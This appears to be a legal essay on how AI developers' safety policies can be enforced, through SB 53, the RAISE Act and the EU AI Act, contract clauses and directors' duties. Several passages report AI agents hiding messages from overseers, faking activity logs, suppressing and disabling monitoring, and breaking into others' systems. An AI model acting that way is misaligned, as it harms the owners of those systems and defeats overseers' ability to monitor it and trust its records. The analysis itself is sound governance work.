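|---|---|---|
| Statutory framework | A violation in itself | Probably a second violation |
| Separate voluntary policy | Not a violation in itself | A violation if it materially misleads people about catastrophic risk |
| Internal rule that nobody outside has seen | Not a violation, unless the framework commits the company to following that rule | No violation, because the public saw no statement |

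### Which of a developer's documents are law

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. The voluntary policy contains its plans for automated research and its conditional promises to delay development. Breaking those promises would therefore violate SB 53 only if the compliance framework repeated them, or if Anthropic had made misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment matters for this reason. SB 53 requires the framework to describe an approach to internal use, but the description doesn't have to include a commitment that the company could break.

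OpenAI also has two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. If the second is the one OpenAI must follow under SB 53, its statement that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" gives the attorney general little to enforce. The Preparedness Framework is firmer about safeguards for High and Critical models, so the attorney general would have more to enforce if it is binding too.

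Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which predates SB 53, includes a commitment to review safety cases for internal use. That commitment is a legal duty in California only if Google has adopted the document as its framework under SB 53 or repeated the commitment in its SB 53 framework.

A document's title may not determine whether SB 53 covers it. The law defines a frontier AI framework by its function, as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy does much of that. The attorney general could argue that a company cannot exempt such a document by calling it voluntary. The company would reply that the law requires only one framework, that it has published one, and that punishing it for breaking additional promises would discourage it from making them. The company's reading fits the wording better, but the attorney general's is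 plausible enough that a cautious lawyer would keep firm promises out of both documents.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under the compliance duty came within six weeks of the duty taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The group said this classification also required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

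OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to a model that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a task for a long time without help. The wording was indeed ambiguous, since a careful independent reader had concluded only that the rule "probably" applied to large-scale internal use. The Midas Project replied that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

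That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's conduct, but it doesn't prove a violation. In contract cases, courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. When a law imposes penalties, they may be more inclined to read the term in the defendant's favor. If they took that approach to SB 53, a developer would gain from writing an unclear framework. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", which left open whether it would investigate.

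### Why California sued OpenAI under other laws

The state's emergency services office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, though the attack looks like the sort of event that an AI safety law should cover. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local.

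Most of SB 53's categories of reportable incident require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the attack caused none of these. The remaining category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. METR found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds close to this. Snow spoke before METR published those findings on 26 August. The state could still reasonably argue that an attack on one company's servers did not show a materially higher risk of a billion-dollar disaster.

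*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Wiener thinks it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but now also wants it strengthened. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's request that the law cover models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Under the proposal, these would include conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, even if no one was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify.

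Constantin, citing Politico, also reports that the incident fell outside the enforcement rules. But only the duty to report an incident depends on harm or danger, and a developer must comply with its framework either way. If OpenAI's statutory framework had promised that agents in testing would have no route to the internet, their escape could have been a violation even if OpenAI didn't have to report it to the state.

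In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta brought claims against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, but neither was brought under SB 53. One reason is probably that SB 53 offers only a penalty when a developer breaks its framework, and the state also wants court-ordered changes. The two claims also avoid an argument over which document was OpenAI's framework and what it required.

A violation of SB 53 could still support the "unlawful" prong of the unfair competition claim, but the unlawful conduct that International Business Times UK describes is mainly agents entering other people's systems without permission, including Australian government websites in June. Bonta could therefore win without a judge deciding what SB 53's compliance duty means.

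Some of his evidence would suit an SB 53 claim. According to the Associated Press, he says in the complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53 requires frameworks to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what it promised in its framework to do about that risk and whether it kept that promise.

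Bonta may also be able to enforce duties that don't come from SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the agreement he signed with OpenAI over its restructuring in 2025 required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Such an agreement binds only the company that signed it, but the state can negotiate its terms, which it cannot do with a framework under SB 53.

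### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a framework for managing severe risks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The invented company would gain little by arguing that it had broken only a California rule, since it would face a similar duty in New York.

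The European Union's AI Act instead imposes duties directly on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

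A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories write a safety framework that covers loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They define an acceptable level of risk in advance and agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within it. They must send the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, and of any update, within five business days, with an explanation of what changed and why.

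| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Above $10^{26}$ operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

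If the invented company had signed the Code and put its promise in its European framework, lifting the rule at 88 would not automatically break the AI Act. The Code is one way to comply, so the company could try to show that it had adequately reduced the risk by other means. California's law is stricter here because breaking the promise is itself the violation.

The Commission has much stronger powers once it finds a problem. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it could repeat the test with planted actions instead of relying on the company's report. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. If a provider offers commitments during an investigation, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision. For example, the invented company might offer to restore human approval until its monitoring scored 95. For a company with $20 billion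 in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

European law is less certain to cover agents that a developer uses only internally. The AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that a provider places on the EU market. Signatories to the Code agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but a model that a company builds in California and keeps for its own research may fall outside the Act.

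### When the company writes the rule

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that he thought SB 53's requirements were low. He said a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", describe it honestly and follow it until the company changes it. Developers might respond to a law like this by promising less. Even if they do not, requiring them to follow their policies does not make vague commitments more precise or name the decision-maker, whom Stelling and colleagues often could not identify.

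Supporters can reply that regulators do not know enough to write the tests. Anthropic spent years trying to measure when a model was dangerous and still found the results ambiguous, and a legislature that fixed a test in 2025 might have chosen one that was useless a year later. A developer can update its own policy as the science changes. The ten required subjects also prevent a company from ignoring internal use or outside evaluation altogether, and publication lets people compare its policy with its rivals'. This is a good case for letting companies write the first draft but a weaker one for letting them write the final version, since a regulator could review the text or reject a plainly inadequate threshold without inventing its own tests.

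### Relying on one public official

An attorney general has limited staff and many other duties, and may hesitate to sue a company that employs thousands of people in the state. If the attorney general does nothing about the hypothetical breach, nobody else can seek the penalty under SB 53. Some employees have legal protection when they report a violation, but they cannot make the state act on it.

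There are still reasons to have a prosecutor decide which violations to pursue. Anthropic itself disclosed that it once finished a round of evaluations three days late. If any citizen could have sought a penalty for that, the company would have had good reason to set looser deadlines or say nothing. A prosecutor can ignore the delay, pursue the score of 88, and subpoena the test report before suing.

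SB 53 gives people harmed by a breach no direct claim, but it preserves their existing claims by providing that its duties do not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". That leaves two indirect routes in California, neither of which has been tested against an AI framework.

In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law over violations of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed the provision that let them sue under the banking law directly. A subscriber who lost money because a developer broke its promise could similarly argue that the developer's conduct was unlawful under SB 53. The developer would answer that the legislature reserved enforcement for the attorney general, but the text reserves only the civil penalty, and the subscriber would be seeking an injunction or a refund.

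An injured person could also sue for negligence. California law presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute and caused the kind of injury the statute aimed to prevent, to someone the statute aimed to protect. A hospital patient injured after an unapproved agent disabled an alarm could point to the developer's violation of its own framework. But SB 53 addresses disasters that harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a court might decide that one patient's injury is not the kind of harm the legislature meant to prevent.

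Neither route helps before someone suffers a loss. Before then, the attorney general could combine the two statutes by using the SB 53 violation to establish an unlawful practice and seeking an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. A judge could order the company to restore human approval until it met its own standard. This may be the most effective use of SB 53, and the $1 million penalty ceiling wouldn't limit it.

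### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a whole subject. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence agency contracted for AI agents to act without human approval, that contract might therefore override a developer's promise to require it, at least for work under the contract.

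Newsom signed the bill with federal inaction in mind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes him as saying that California had a role to play "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The statute also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also violates California law. The option doesn't cover the duty of a developer to follow its own framework.

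Both Congress and the executive branch have so far attempted to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing them. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed a plan to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. Congress passed the bill without it. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission had already asked whether it could use its powers to override state AI laws. California's attorney general and 23 others objected in a letter, according to the same office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

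None of this repealed SB 53. A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, and a federal agency can displace state law only within the authority Congress has given it. California officials were still applying SB 53's reporting threshold in August 2026, when OpenAI asked the state to extend the law. The threat remains serious because Congress could end the compliance duty with a single provision, and the Justice Department can challenge the law without a new statute.

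MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that similar laws in California and New York could better resist pre-emption. That is probably true politically, because developers have a weaker complaint about conflicting rules when two large states require nearly the same thing. The similarity offers little legal protection, since Congress can override two matching statutes as easily as one.

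The wording of a federal pre-emption law would determine which state laws survived. Proposals to pre-empt state AI laws have often spared laws that apply to every business, as the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law do. If Congress displaced SB 53 but kept such an exception, Bonta could continue his case against OpenAI. However, the invented company's framework would become a voluntary policy again, and lifting the approval rule at 88 would be unlawful only if it broke some other law.

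## Can a contract give outsiders the right to enforce?

If Congress pre-empted SB 53, developers would still have to keep the promises in their contracts. A safety policy is usually not a contract, but a developer could copy a commitment from its policy into one, and the parties could agree that an outsider, called a third-party beneficiary, may enforce it. In *Lawrence v. Fox* (1859), Holly owed Lawrence $300 and lent Fox the same amount in return for Fox's promise to pay it to Lawrence. Fox didn't pay, and New York's highest court let Lawrence sue him, although the two had no agreement.

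### Intended and incidental beneficiaries

Most people who benefit from a contract cannot enforce it. If a woman pays a builder to repair her father's roof, the neighbours may also gain from a better-looking street, but of these outsiders only the father has a plausible claim against the builder. Section 302 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts calls the father an intended beneficiary and the neighbours incidental ones. Intended beneficiaries must show that giving them a right to performance would carry out the contracting parties' intentions. They must also show either that performance would pay a debt owed to them, as in Lawrence's case, or that the person who obtained the promise meant them to benefit from it.

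California's test is stricter about purpose. Sharmalee Goonewardene sued her employer, the travel company Altour, over unpaid wages, and then added ADP, the company that ran its payroll. The National Law Review puts the alleged errors at $6,144. Under the California Supreme Court's *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC*, decided in 2019, an outsider has to establish three things:

- The outsider would probably benefit from the contract.
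- Giving the outsider that benefit was a motivating purpose of the contracting parties.
- Letting the outsider sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

Goonewardene would have benefited from accurate payroll, but the court held that Altour had not hired ADP to benefit her. The law firm Haight Brown & Bonesteel explains that Altour wanted to stop managing its own payroll, and its employees gained only incidentally. Horvitz & Levy's *Payroll company protected from liability to its client’s employees* (2019) notes that she could still sue Altour.

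An outsider can satisfy the purpose requirement and still lose. Oakland sued over the National Football League's relocation policy after the Raiders football team left for Las Vegas. The law firm Severson & Werson notes that the policy did benefit Oakland and was partly meant to benefit host cities. But in 2022 a California appeal court rejected the claim because letting cities sue did not fit what the league and its teams could reasonably have expected. That precedent is unfavorable for outsiders seeking to enforce AI safety policies, which developers also write partly to protect other people while keeping the decisions to themselves.

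Suppose the invented company hires an evaluator under a contract that repeats its promise to keep human approval until the monitoring scores 95. The owner of a computer system that the agents might attack would benefit from that promise. But the company could say it signed the contract to get a reliable test, and that neither party expected outsiders to sue. The contract could largely prevent that argument by naming the people the promise protects and stating who may enforce it.

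English law makes the drafting easier. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. They can also enforce a term that purports to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend them to enforce it. The contract has to identify the outsider by name, class or description, but the outsider need not exist yet, so a term could protect a nonprofit founded later. Many commercial contracts exclude the Act, and American ones often contain a standard sentence denying rights to third parties. Anyone adding an enforcement clause has to delete any such wording or make an exception to it.

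### Promises that outsiders could not use

An outsider must also identify a promise that the defendant actually made. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), workers in five countries sued over conditions in factories that supplied Wal-Mart. The supply contracts included a code of conduct on matters such as pay, working hours and forced labour, and allowed Wal-Mart to inspect the factories. The workers alleged that Wal-Mart had failed to monitor its suppliers properly and knew that they often broke the code. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld the dismissal. Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect the factories but had not promised to inspect them, so the workers had no such promise to enforce.

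The suppliers had promised to follow the code, but the workers were suing the suppliers' customer. An AI contract could have the same flaw. A clause under which the invented company "may commission an outside evaluation before removing human approval" gives the company an option and leaves outsiders with nothing to enforce. The company would be making a promise if it agreed that it "will not remove human approval until" an evaluator confirms the score.

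Outsiders may also be unable to enforce a contract with a government if it only restates a statute that gives them no right to sue. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the federal health department that capped what they charged certain public hospitals and clinics. The county, which ran some of those facilities, sued Astra and eight other companies for compensation, alleging that they had charged more than the agreed maximum. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the county 8–0. The agreements had no negotiable terms and simply recorded the companies' consent to a price rule in a statute, which Congress had left the department to enforce. Allowing the county to sue over the agreements would have let it get around the lack of a right to sue under the statute.

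A court might apply the same reasoning to a state agency's contract for AI agents if the contract required the seller only to "comply with its framework under SB 53". A user who sued under that term would in effect be enforcing SB 53, and only the attorney general can seek that law's penalty. *Astra* interpreted federal law, so a California court could distinguish it. The user would have a stronger claim if the agency had negotiated a separate promise, such as the score of 95, and had stated in the contract that users could enforce it.

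The remedy in a government contract can also count against outsiders who try to enforce the contract. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), companies had taken federal money to train and hire unemployed people in East Los Angeles, and residents sued when the companies fell short. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not enforce the contracts, partly because the contracts provided for refunds to the government and had a government official resolve disputes. A court might likewise stop outsiders from enforcing a procurement contract that required the developer to pay the agency a fine for removing human approval.

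### The Vizio case

The most closely watched attempt to enforce a public promise this way concerns smart televisions. In 2018, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, bought a Vizio set that ran on Linux and other open-source software. The GNU General Public License let Vizio use that software for free but required it to share the source code, the form of the program that people can read and change. The nonprofit found Vizio's responses inadequate and sued in California in October 2021, as a buyer of the television rather than an author of the software. It asked for no money. According to its *Current Status of Vizio Case*, it wants specific performance, a court order that would make Vizio hand over the code as the contract requires.

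Vizio first argued that federal copyright law displaced the claim. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in 2022 because the contract claim included an element that copyright law did not cover. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that in December 2023 the state judge also rejected the copyright argument and refused to end the case before trial.

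Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* describes two later rulings. In December 2025 the judge decided that the licence did not require Vizio to let buyers reinstall modified software or to keep the television working afterwards. In February 2026 the judge left it to a jury to decide whether a buyer can enforce the licence at all, because the evidence about what the licence was meant to do was disputed.

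The trial was due to begin on 10 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad*. On 4 December 2026, the case page of the plaintiff, Software Freedom Conservancy, still listed the lawsuit as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026". But the Conservancy had last updated the page on 27 February, so it does not show whether a jury heard the case in August.

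The case has taken more than five years, partly because the licence doesn't state whether buyers may sue. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the licence, has also said publicly that enforcement falls to copyright holders, which makes the nonprofit's reading harder to defend. A clause for AI agents could avoid this argument by stating who may enforce it.

The nonprofit has a second claim that does not depend on third-party rights. It says a menu on the television offered the source code to anyone who asked, and that one of its employees accepted the offer through customer support. Baker Botts reports that the jury must also settle who made the request and when. The invented company could make a similar direct offer inside its product, for example by promising to send the evaluator's latest confirmation to any subscriber who requests it. A subscriber who asked and got nothing might have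 their own contract claim, but only for the document.

### Making the enforcer a party

After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. They agreed to accept independent inspections, to require their suppliers to repair dangerous factories, and to negotiate commercial terms that let the factories afford the repairs. Disputes went first to a committee with equal numbers of union and brand representatives, and then to binding arbitration.

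Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used the arbitration clause in 2016 to bring claims against two brands. They said the brands had not made suppliers complete repairs by the deadlines or helped make the repairs affordable. In 2017 the arbitrators, working under the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, ruled that the claims could go ahead, and both brands then settled. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers. The other settlement's terms and both brands' names are confidential.

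The unions did not have to prove that anyone intended them to benefit, because they had signed the agreement. This is the main difference from *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, where workers tried to enforce a contract between two other parties. Having the unions as signatories also gave the workers an enforcer with lawyers and access to information from the factories. But the arbitrators never decided whether the brands had broken their promises. The unions filed claims in July and October 2016, and the second settlement came about 15 months after the claim it probably resolved. That delay may be tolerable for a factory repair, but an AI agent could take many unapproved actions in that time.

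### Which contract could hold the promise

A developer already signs many contracts that could include the invented commitment. The other party needs a reason to ask for the promise and enough bargaining power to get it.

| Contract | Why it might work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator agreement | The evaluator already has to measure the score | The evaluator depends on the developer for access and perhaps for income |
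| Cloud contract | The provider can cut off computing power | The provider earns money from heavy use, and some providers own part of the developer |
| Business customer's terms | A large customer can refuse to buy without the promise | The customer may want protection only for itself |
| Government procurement | A big public buyer can demand terms for the public's benefit | Courts may reserve enforcement for the government, which might itself want less supervision |
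| Insurance | The insurer loses money if agents cause damage | The approval rule may be only a condition of cover |
| Agreement between developers | Rivals have the expertise and money to sue one another | It may break competition law, and the rivals may agree to overlook breaches |

Insurance is the least suitable of these for giving outsiders a right to sue. An insurer might agree to cover the company only while people approve its AI agents' actions. If the company dropped that requirement, the insurer could refuse to pay for the damage, which might leave the victims worse off. The insurer could still persuade the company to keep the requirement by charging higher premiums without it, but this would not give outsiders a claim.

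A large business customer is probably the best place to start. A bank that wants coding agents for 2,000 engineers has bargaining power. It also has a reason to care how the company supervises agents for other customers, since an unsupervised one could attack the bank. The contract should therefore cover every agent the company runs. Otherwise the company could keep human approval for the bank's agents and drop it for all others without breaking its promise.

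### A clause for the invented commitment

The following clause could go in that bank's contract. The Agent Oversight Trust is an invented nonprofit.

> 1. The company will require human approval before each action that its coding agents take on the open internet, for any customer, until the evaluator named in this contract confirms in writing that the company's monitoring catches at least 95 of 100 planted unauthorised actions.
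> 2. One purpose of this promise is to protect people whose computer systems the agents can reach. The Agent Oversight Trust may enforce it as if the Trust had signed this contract. This clause gives nobody else a right to sue and does not remove any right that anyone has under other law.
> 3. The company will send the Trust the result of every test, and notice of any change to the approval rule, within two days.
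> 4. If the Trust believes that the company has broken the promise, it will say so in writing. The company then has five days to restore human approval or produce the evaluator's confirmation. The Trust need not wait if serious harm is likely in the meantime, or if the company has broken the promise before.
> 5. An arbitrator in San Francisco will decide any dispute within 30 days of the end of that period and publish the decision. Either side may ask a California court for an urgent order, or to enforce the decision.
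> 6. If the company has broken the promise, the arbitrator will order it to restore human approval until it meets the condition in paragraph 1. The company will also pay the Trust's reasonable costs, and $50,000 a day into a fund for people whom AI agents have harmed. The daily payments start when the five days end or, if the company hid the breach, on the day the breach began.
> 7. The company and the customer may not change or cancel this clause without the Trust's written consent. It remains in force for one year after the rest of the contract ends.

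The second paragraph of the clause is meant to satisfy *Goonewardene*. It states the purpose of the promise and shows that both parties expect the Trust to sue, so a court would have little reason to look for a hidden intention. The clause also makes the Trust the only beneficiary, although the clause protects far more people.

The clause needs its third paragraph because the invented company tells nobody about the 88, and a right to sue is not much use to a Trust that never hears about the breach. A dishonest company could still withhold the result, but it would then be breaking a second promise, and that breach would be very easy to prove once the report comes out.

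Arbitration suits this dispute because arbitrators do not have to apply the federal standing rules that might exclude a nonprofit with no injury of its own. State courts, which can enforce the arbitrator's decision, do not have to either. The hearings are private, but the decision has to be public because the public has an interest in the result. The Trust can go straight to a judge in an emergency.

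### When the parties can no longer cancel

A common objection to third-party rights is that the people who created them can take them away. Section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts gives the usual American answer. The contracting parties may generally change or cancel the promise until one of these things happens:

- The beneficiary reasonably relies on the promise and materially changes position because of it.
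- The beneficiary sues to enforce it.
- The beneficiary accepts it at the request of one of the contracting parties.

The beneficiary has to do this before hearing about the change. The parties can also give up their power to make changes by stating in the contract that any change will be ineffective, as the last paragraph of the model clause is meant to do.

Suppose the company and the bank agree in June to lower the threshold to 85. A system owner who had never heard of the promise would have no fixed right to the old score, even if the contract named all system owners as beneficiaries. A software firm that had switched off its own controls because of the promise probably would have one. If the Trust signs a one-page acceptance at the company's request on the day of the contract, its rights become fixed immediately, even if it never relied on the promise, and the June agreement would not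 affect them.

California's Civil Code lets a beneficiary enforce a contract "at any time before the parties thereto rescind it", so a cautious drafter there would want both the signed acceptance and the express limit on changes. Under the English Act, the parties can no longer remove the right once the beneficiary has told the promisor that it accepts the term, or has relied on the term in a way the promisor knew about or should have foreseen. The contract can override those rules, so an English version should omit the usual sentence letting the parties vary their agreement without anyone else's consent.

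The promise could still end, since the bank could let its contract expire and the company would be free a year later. A longer period would protect people better, but the company might refuse to sign it, and reasonably so, because monitoring methods change so quickly. In the meantime, the Trust could consent to a better test. Its consent would be more reliable evidence than the company's own explanation that the change was an honest correction rather than a convenient one.

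### Why an order matters more than money

Before an accident, the Trust has lost nothing except the cost of dealing with the breach. Ordinary contract damages compensate for a loss and do not punish, so a court that followed the ordinary rules might award the Trust one dollar. The company could pay that and keep running its agents without approval.

The company could not choose to pay money instead of obeying a court order to restore approval, because disobeying one can be contempt of court. Courts usually refuse to order a party to do what it promised (specific performance) when money would be an adequate substitute, and they are wary of orders that would need constant supervision. Both points help the Trust here, since money cannot replace a safeguard for strangers and the order concerns a setting that is either on or off. An order to "maintain effective monitoring" would be much harder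 to obtain, because the judge might have to decide every few months what "effective" meant.

The daily payment is in the clause to discourage delay and concealment. Suppose the company lifts the rule on 1 June, the Trust learns of it from a leak on 1 September and gives notice that day, and the arbitrator rules on 6 October. If the payments began when the five days ended, the company would owe for 30 days, or $1.5 million. Because it hid the breach, they run from 1 June:

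$$127 \times \$50{,}000 = \$6.35 \text{ million}.$$

The payment is also the part of the clause most open to challenge. California courts generally uphold a sum fixed in advance unless it was unreasonable when the parties signed, but they reject one that bears no reasonable relationship to the harm the parties expected. The figure of $50,000 a day was made up, and the company could object on that ground. The parties could defend a figure better if they based it on the cost of investigating unapproved actions and notifying the owners of affected systems, and recorded the calculation in the contract. If an arbitrator still struck out the payment, the order to restore approval could stand.

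### One nonprofit or the whole public

The clause could instead have let any member of the public enforce the promise. This has a real attraction, because the company could not silence everybody by befriending or exhausting one organisation. Suppose 50,000 subscribers had the right to sue and each, on learning of the breach, independently had one chance in 10,000 of doing so. The chance that at least one of them sued would be

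$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{50{,}000}\approx 0.993.$$

On average there would be five lawsuits, each with its own lawyers and possibly its own interpretation of the test. Judges might disagree about whether to accept the evaluator's method. In *Astra*, the Supreme Court feared similarly conflicting rulings if thousands of hospitals and clinics could sue over drug prices. A company facing that prospect would be less likely to sign. The parties could reduce the problem by requiring all claims to go to one arbitrator, but the company would still have to deal with whoever filed first, including someone who mainly wanted a quick payment.

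A single nonprofit can build up expertise, keep test results confidential where necessary, agree to reasonable changes and overlook trivial breaches. But it might also overlook a serious breach, because the Trust could run out of money or come to depend on grants from the developers it watches. Banning funding from the developer, beyond the recovery of legal costs, would help. So would allowing a second nonprofit to act if the Trust does nothing within 30 days of learning about a breach.

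On balance, one named enforcer with a substitute seems better for seeking an order to restore approval. People harmed by an agent should keep their own claims for damages, and the Trust should not settle those claims for them. The clause preserves their claims.

It would be simpler still for the Trust to sign the contract, as the unions did in Bangladesh. In most American states, the Trust would then have to give something in return for the company's promise, such as its own promise to keep test results confidential and give five days' notice before suing. English law would also allow a deed, a formal document that binds the company even if it gets nothing in return. Customers' bargaining power would still matter, because the bank could refuse to buy until the company had signed with the Trust.

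### Why a developer might sign, and the competition problem

A developer has little reason to give an outsider power over its product. It can already sell agents without making an enforceable promise, and such a promise would remove the freedom to change course that it keeps under its published policy. This objection is serious because third-party law lets outsiders enforce a right that the contracting parties created, but doesn't make the parties create one. The Accord's signatories were under intense public pressure after more than a thousand deaths, far more than an ordinary customer can exert when negotiating a software contract.

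Some developers might agree anyway. A newer company could use the clause to win customers who do not yet trust it, and an established one might accept it to settle a lawsuit. A developer that intends to keep the promise also gives up less by signing than one that wants to be able to break it, so customers could treat willingness to sign as some evidence of that intention. Refusal would be weaker evidence of bad intentions, because an honest company might worry about vexatious lawsuits or about a test that could be out of date by next year.

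Developers might be more willing to sign if their rivals were bound by the same rule, but an agreement between them could break competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed that none would sell unsupervised agents until its own monitoring scored 95, customers could complain that the developers had jointly withheld a product.

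A safety motive would not by itself protect the developers' agreement from an antitrust challenge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The developers' agreement is easier to defend because it sets a safety test and does not restrict prices, and courts often weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its effect on competition. The developers would face less legal risk if an independent body chose the test and any developer could use it.

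Separate contracts between each developer and the same nonprofit would carry less risk than one agreement among them all. Some risk would remain, because a court could still find a common agreement if each developer signed only on the understanding that its rivals would sign too. The nonprofit would also have to avoid passing one developer's test results or release plans to another.

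## Can directors, trustees or shareholders hold a company to its policy?

Directors and shareholders have legal powers over a developer whether or not it signs an enforcement clause. The invented company's directors could order managers to restore human approval today, and its shareholders can sometimes sue directors who neglect their duties. Anthropic has also added a trust, and OpenAI a charitable foundation, to keep the company to its stated mission.

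### Whom directors answer to

Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets those duties even though the companies work in San Francisco. Directors must inform themselves before making a decision and act loyally, which includes acting in good faith. Most Delaware companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a shareholder seeking damages from them usually has to prove bad faith or a conflict of interest.

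If the directors' misconduct costs the company money, the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. Directors rarely sue themselves, so the law lets a shareholder bring a derivative lawsuit on the company's behalf. The shareholder must have owned shares when the misconduct happened. They must also ask the board to sue first, or give specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Any damages go to the company, so a small investor has little to gain.

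### The duty of oversight

In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge approved a settlement with the directors of a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after making illegal payments to doctors. He wrote that directors could be liable for failing to monitor their company, but called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the theory ten years later. A shareholder has to show that the directors either made no real effort to set up a system for reporting central risks to the board, or had one and deliberately ignored its warnings. Directors who tried to monitor the company but did it badly are not liable.

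Almost every such claim failed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people, and the company had to recall everything and stop production. Managers had received positive listeria tests for years, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The directors replied that Blue Bell followed government food safety rules and that managers kept them informed about operations generally. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit continue because food safety was "mission critical" and the board had to make its own effort to monitor it.

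Boeing's shareholders relied on *Marchand* after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. They alleged that the board had no committee for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly, and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. In 2021 a judge let their claim go ahead. The directors' insurers then paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle, and more than three years after the first crash, Boeing agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and create an ombudsperson programme for employees.

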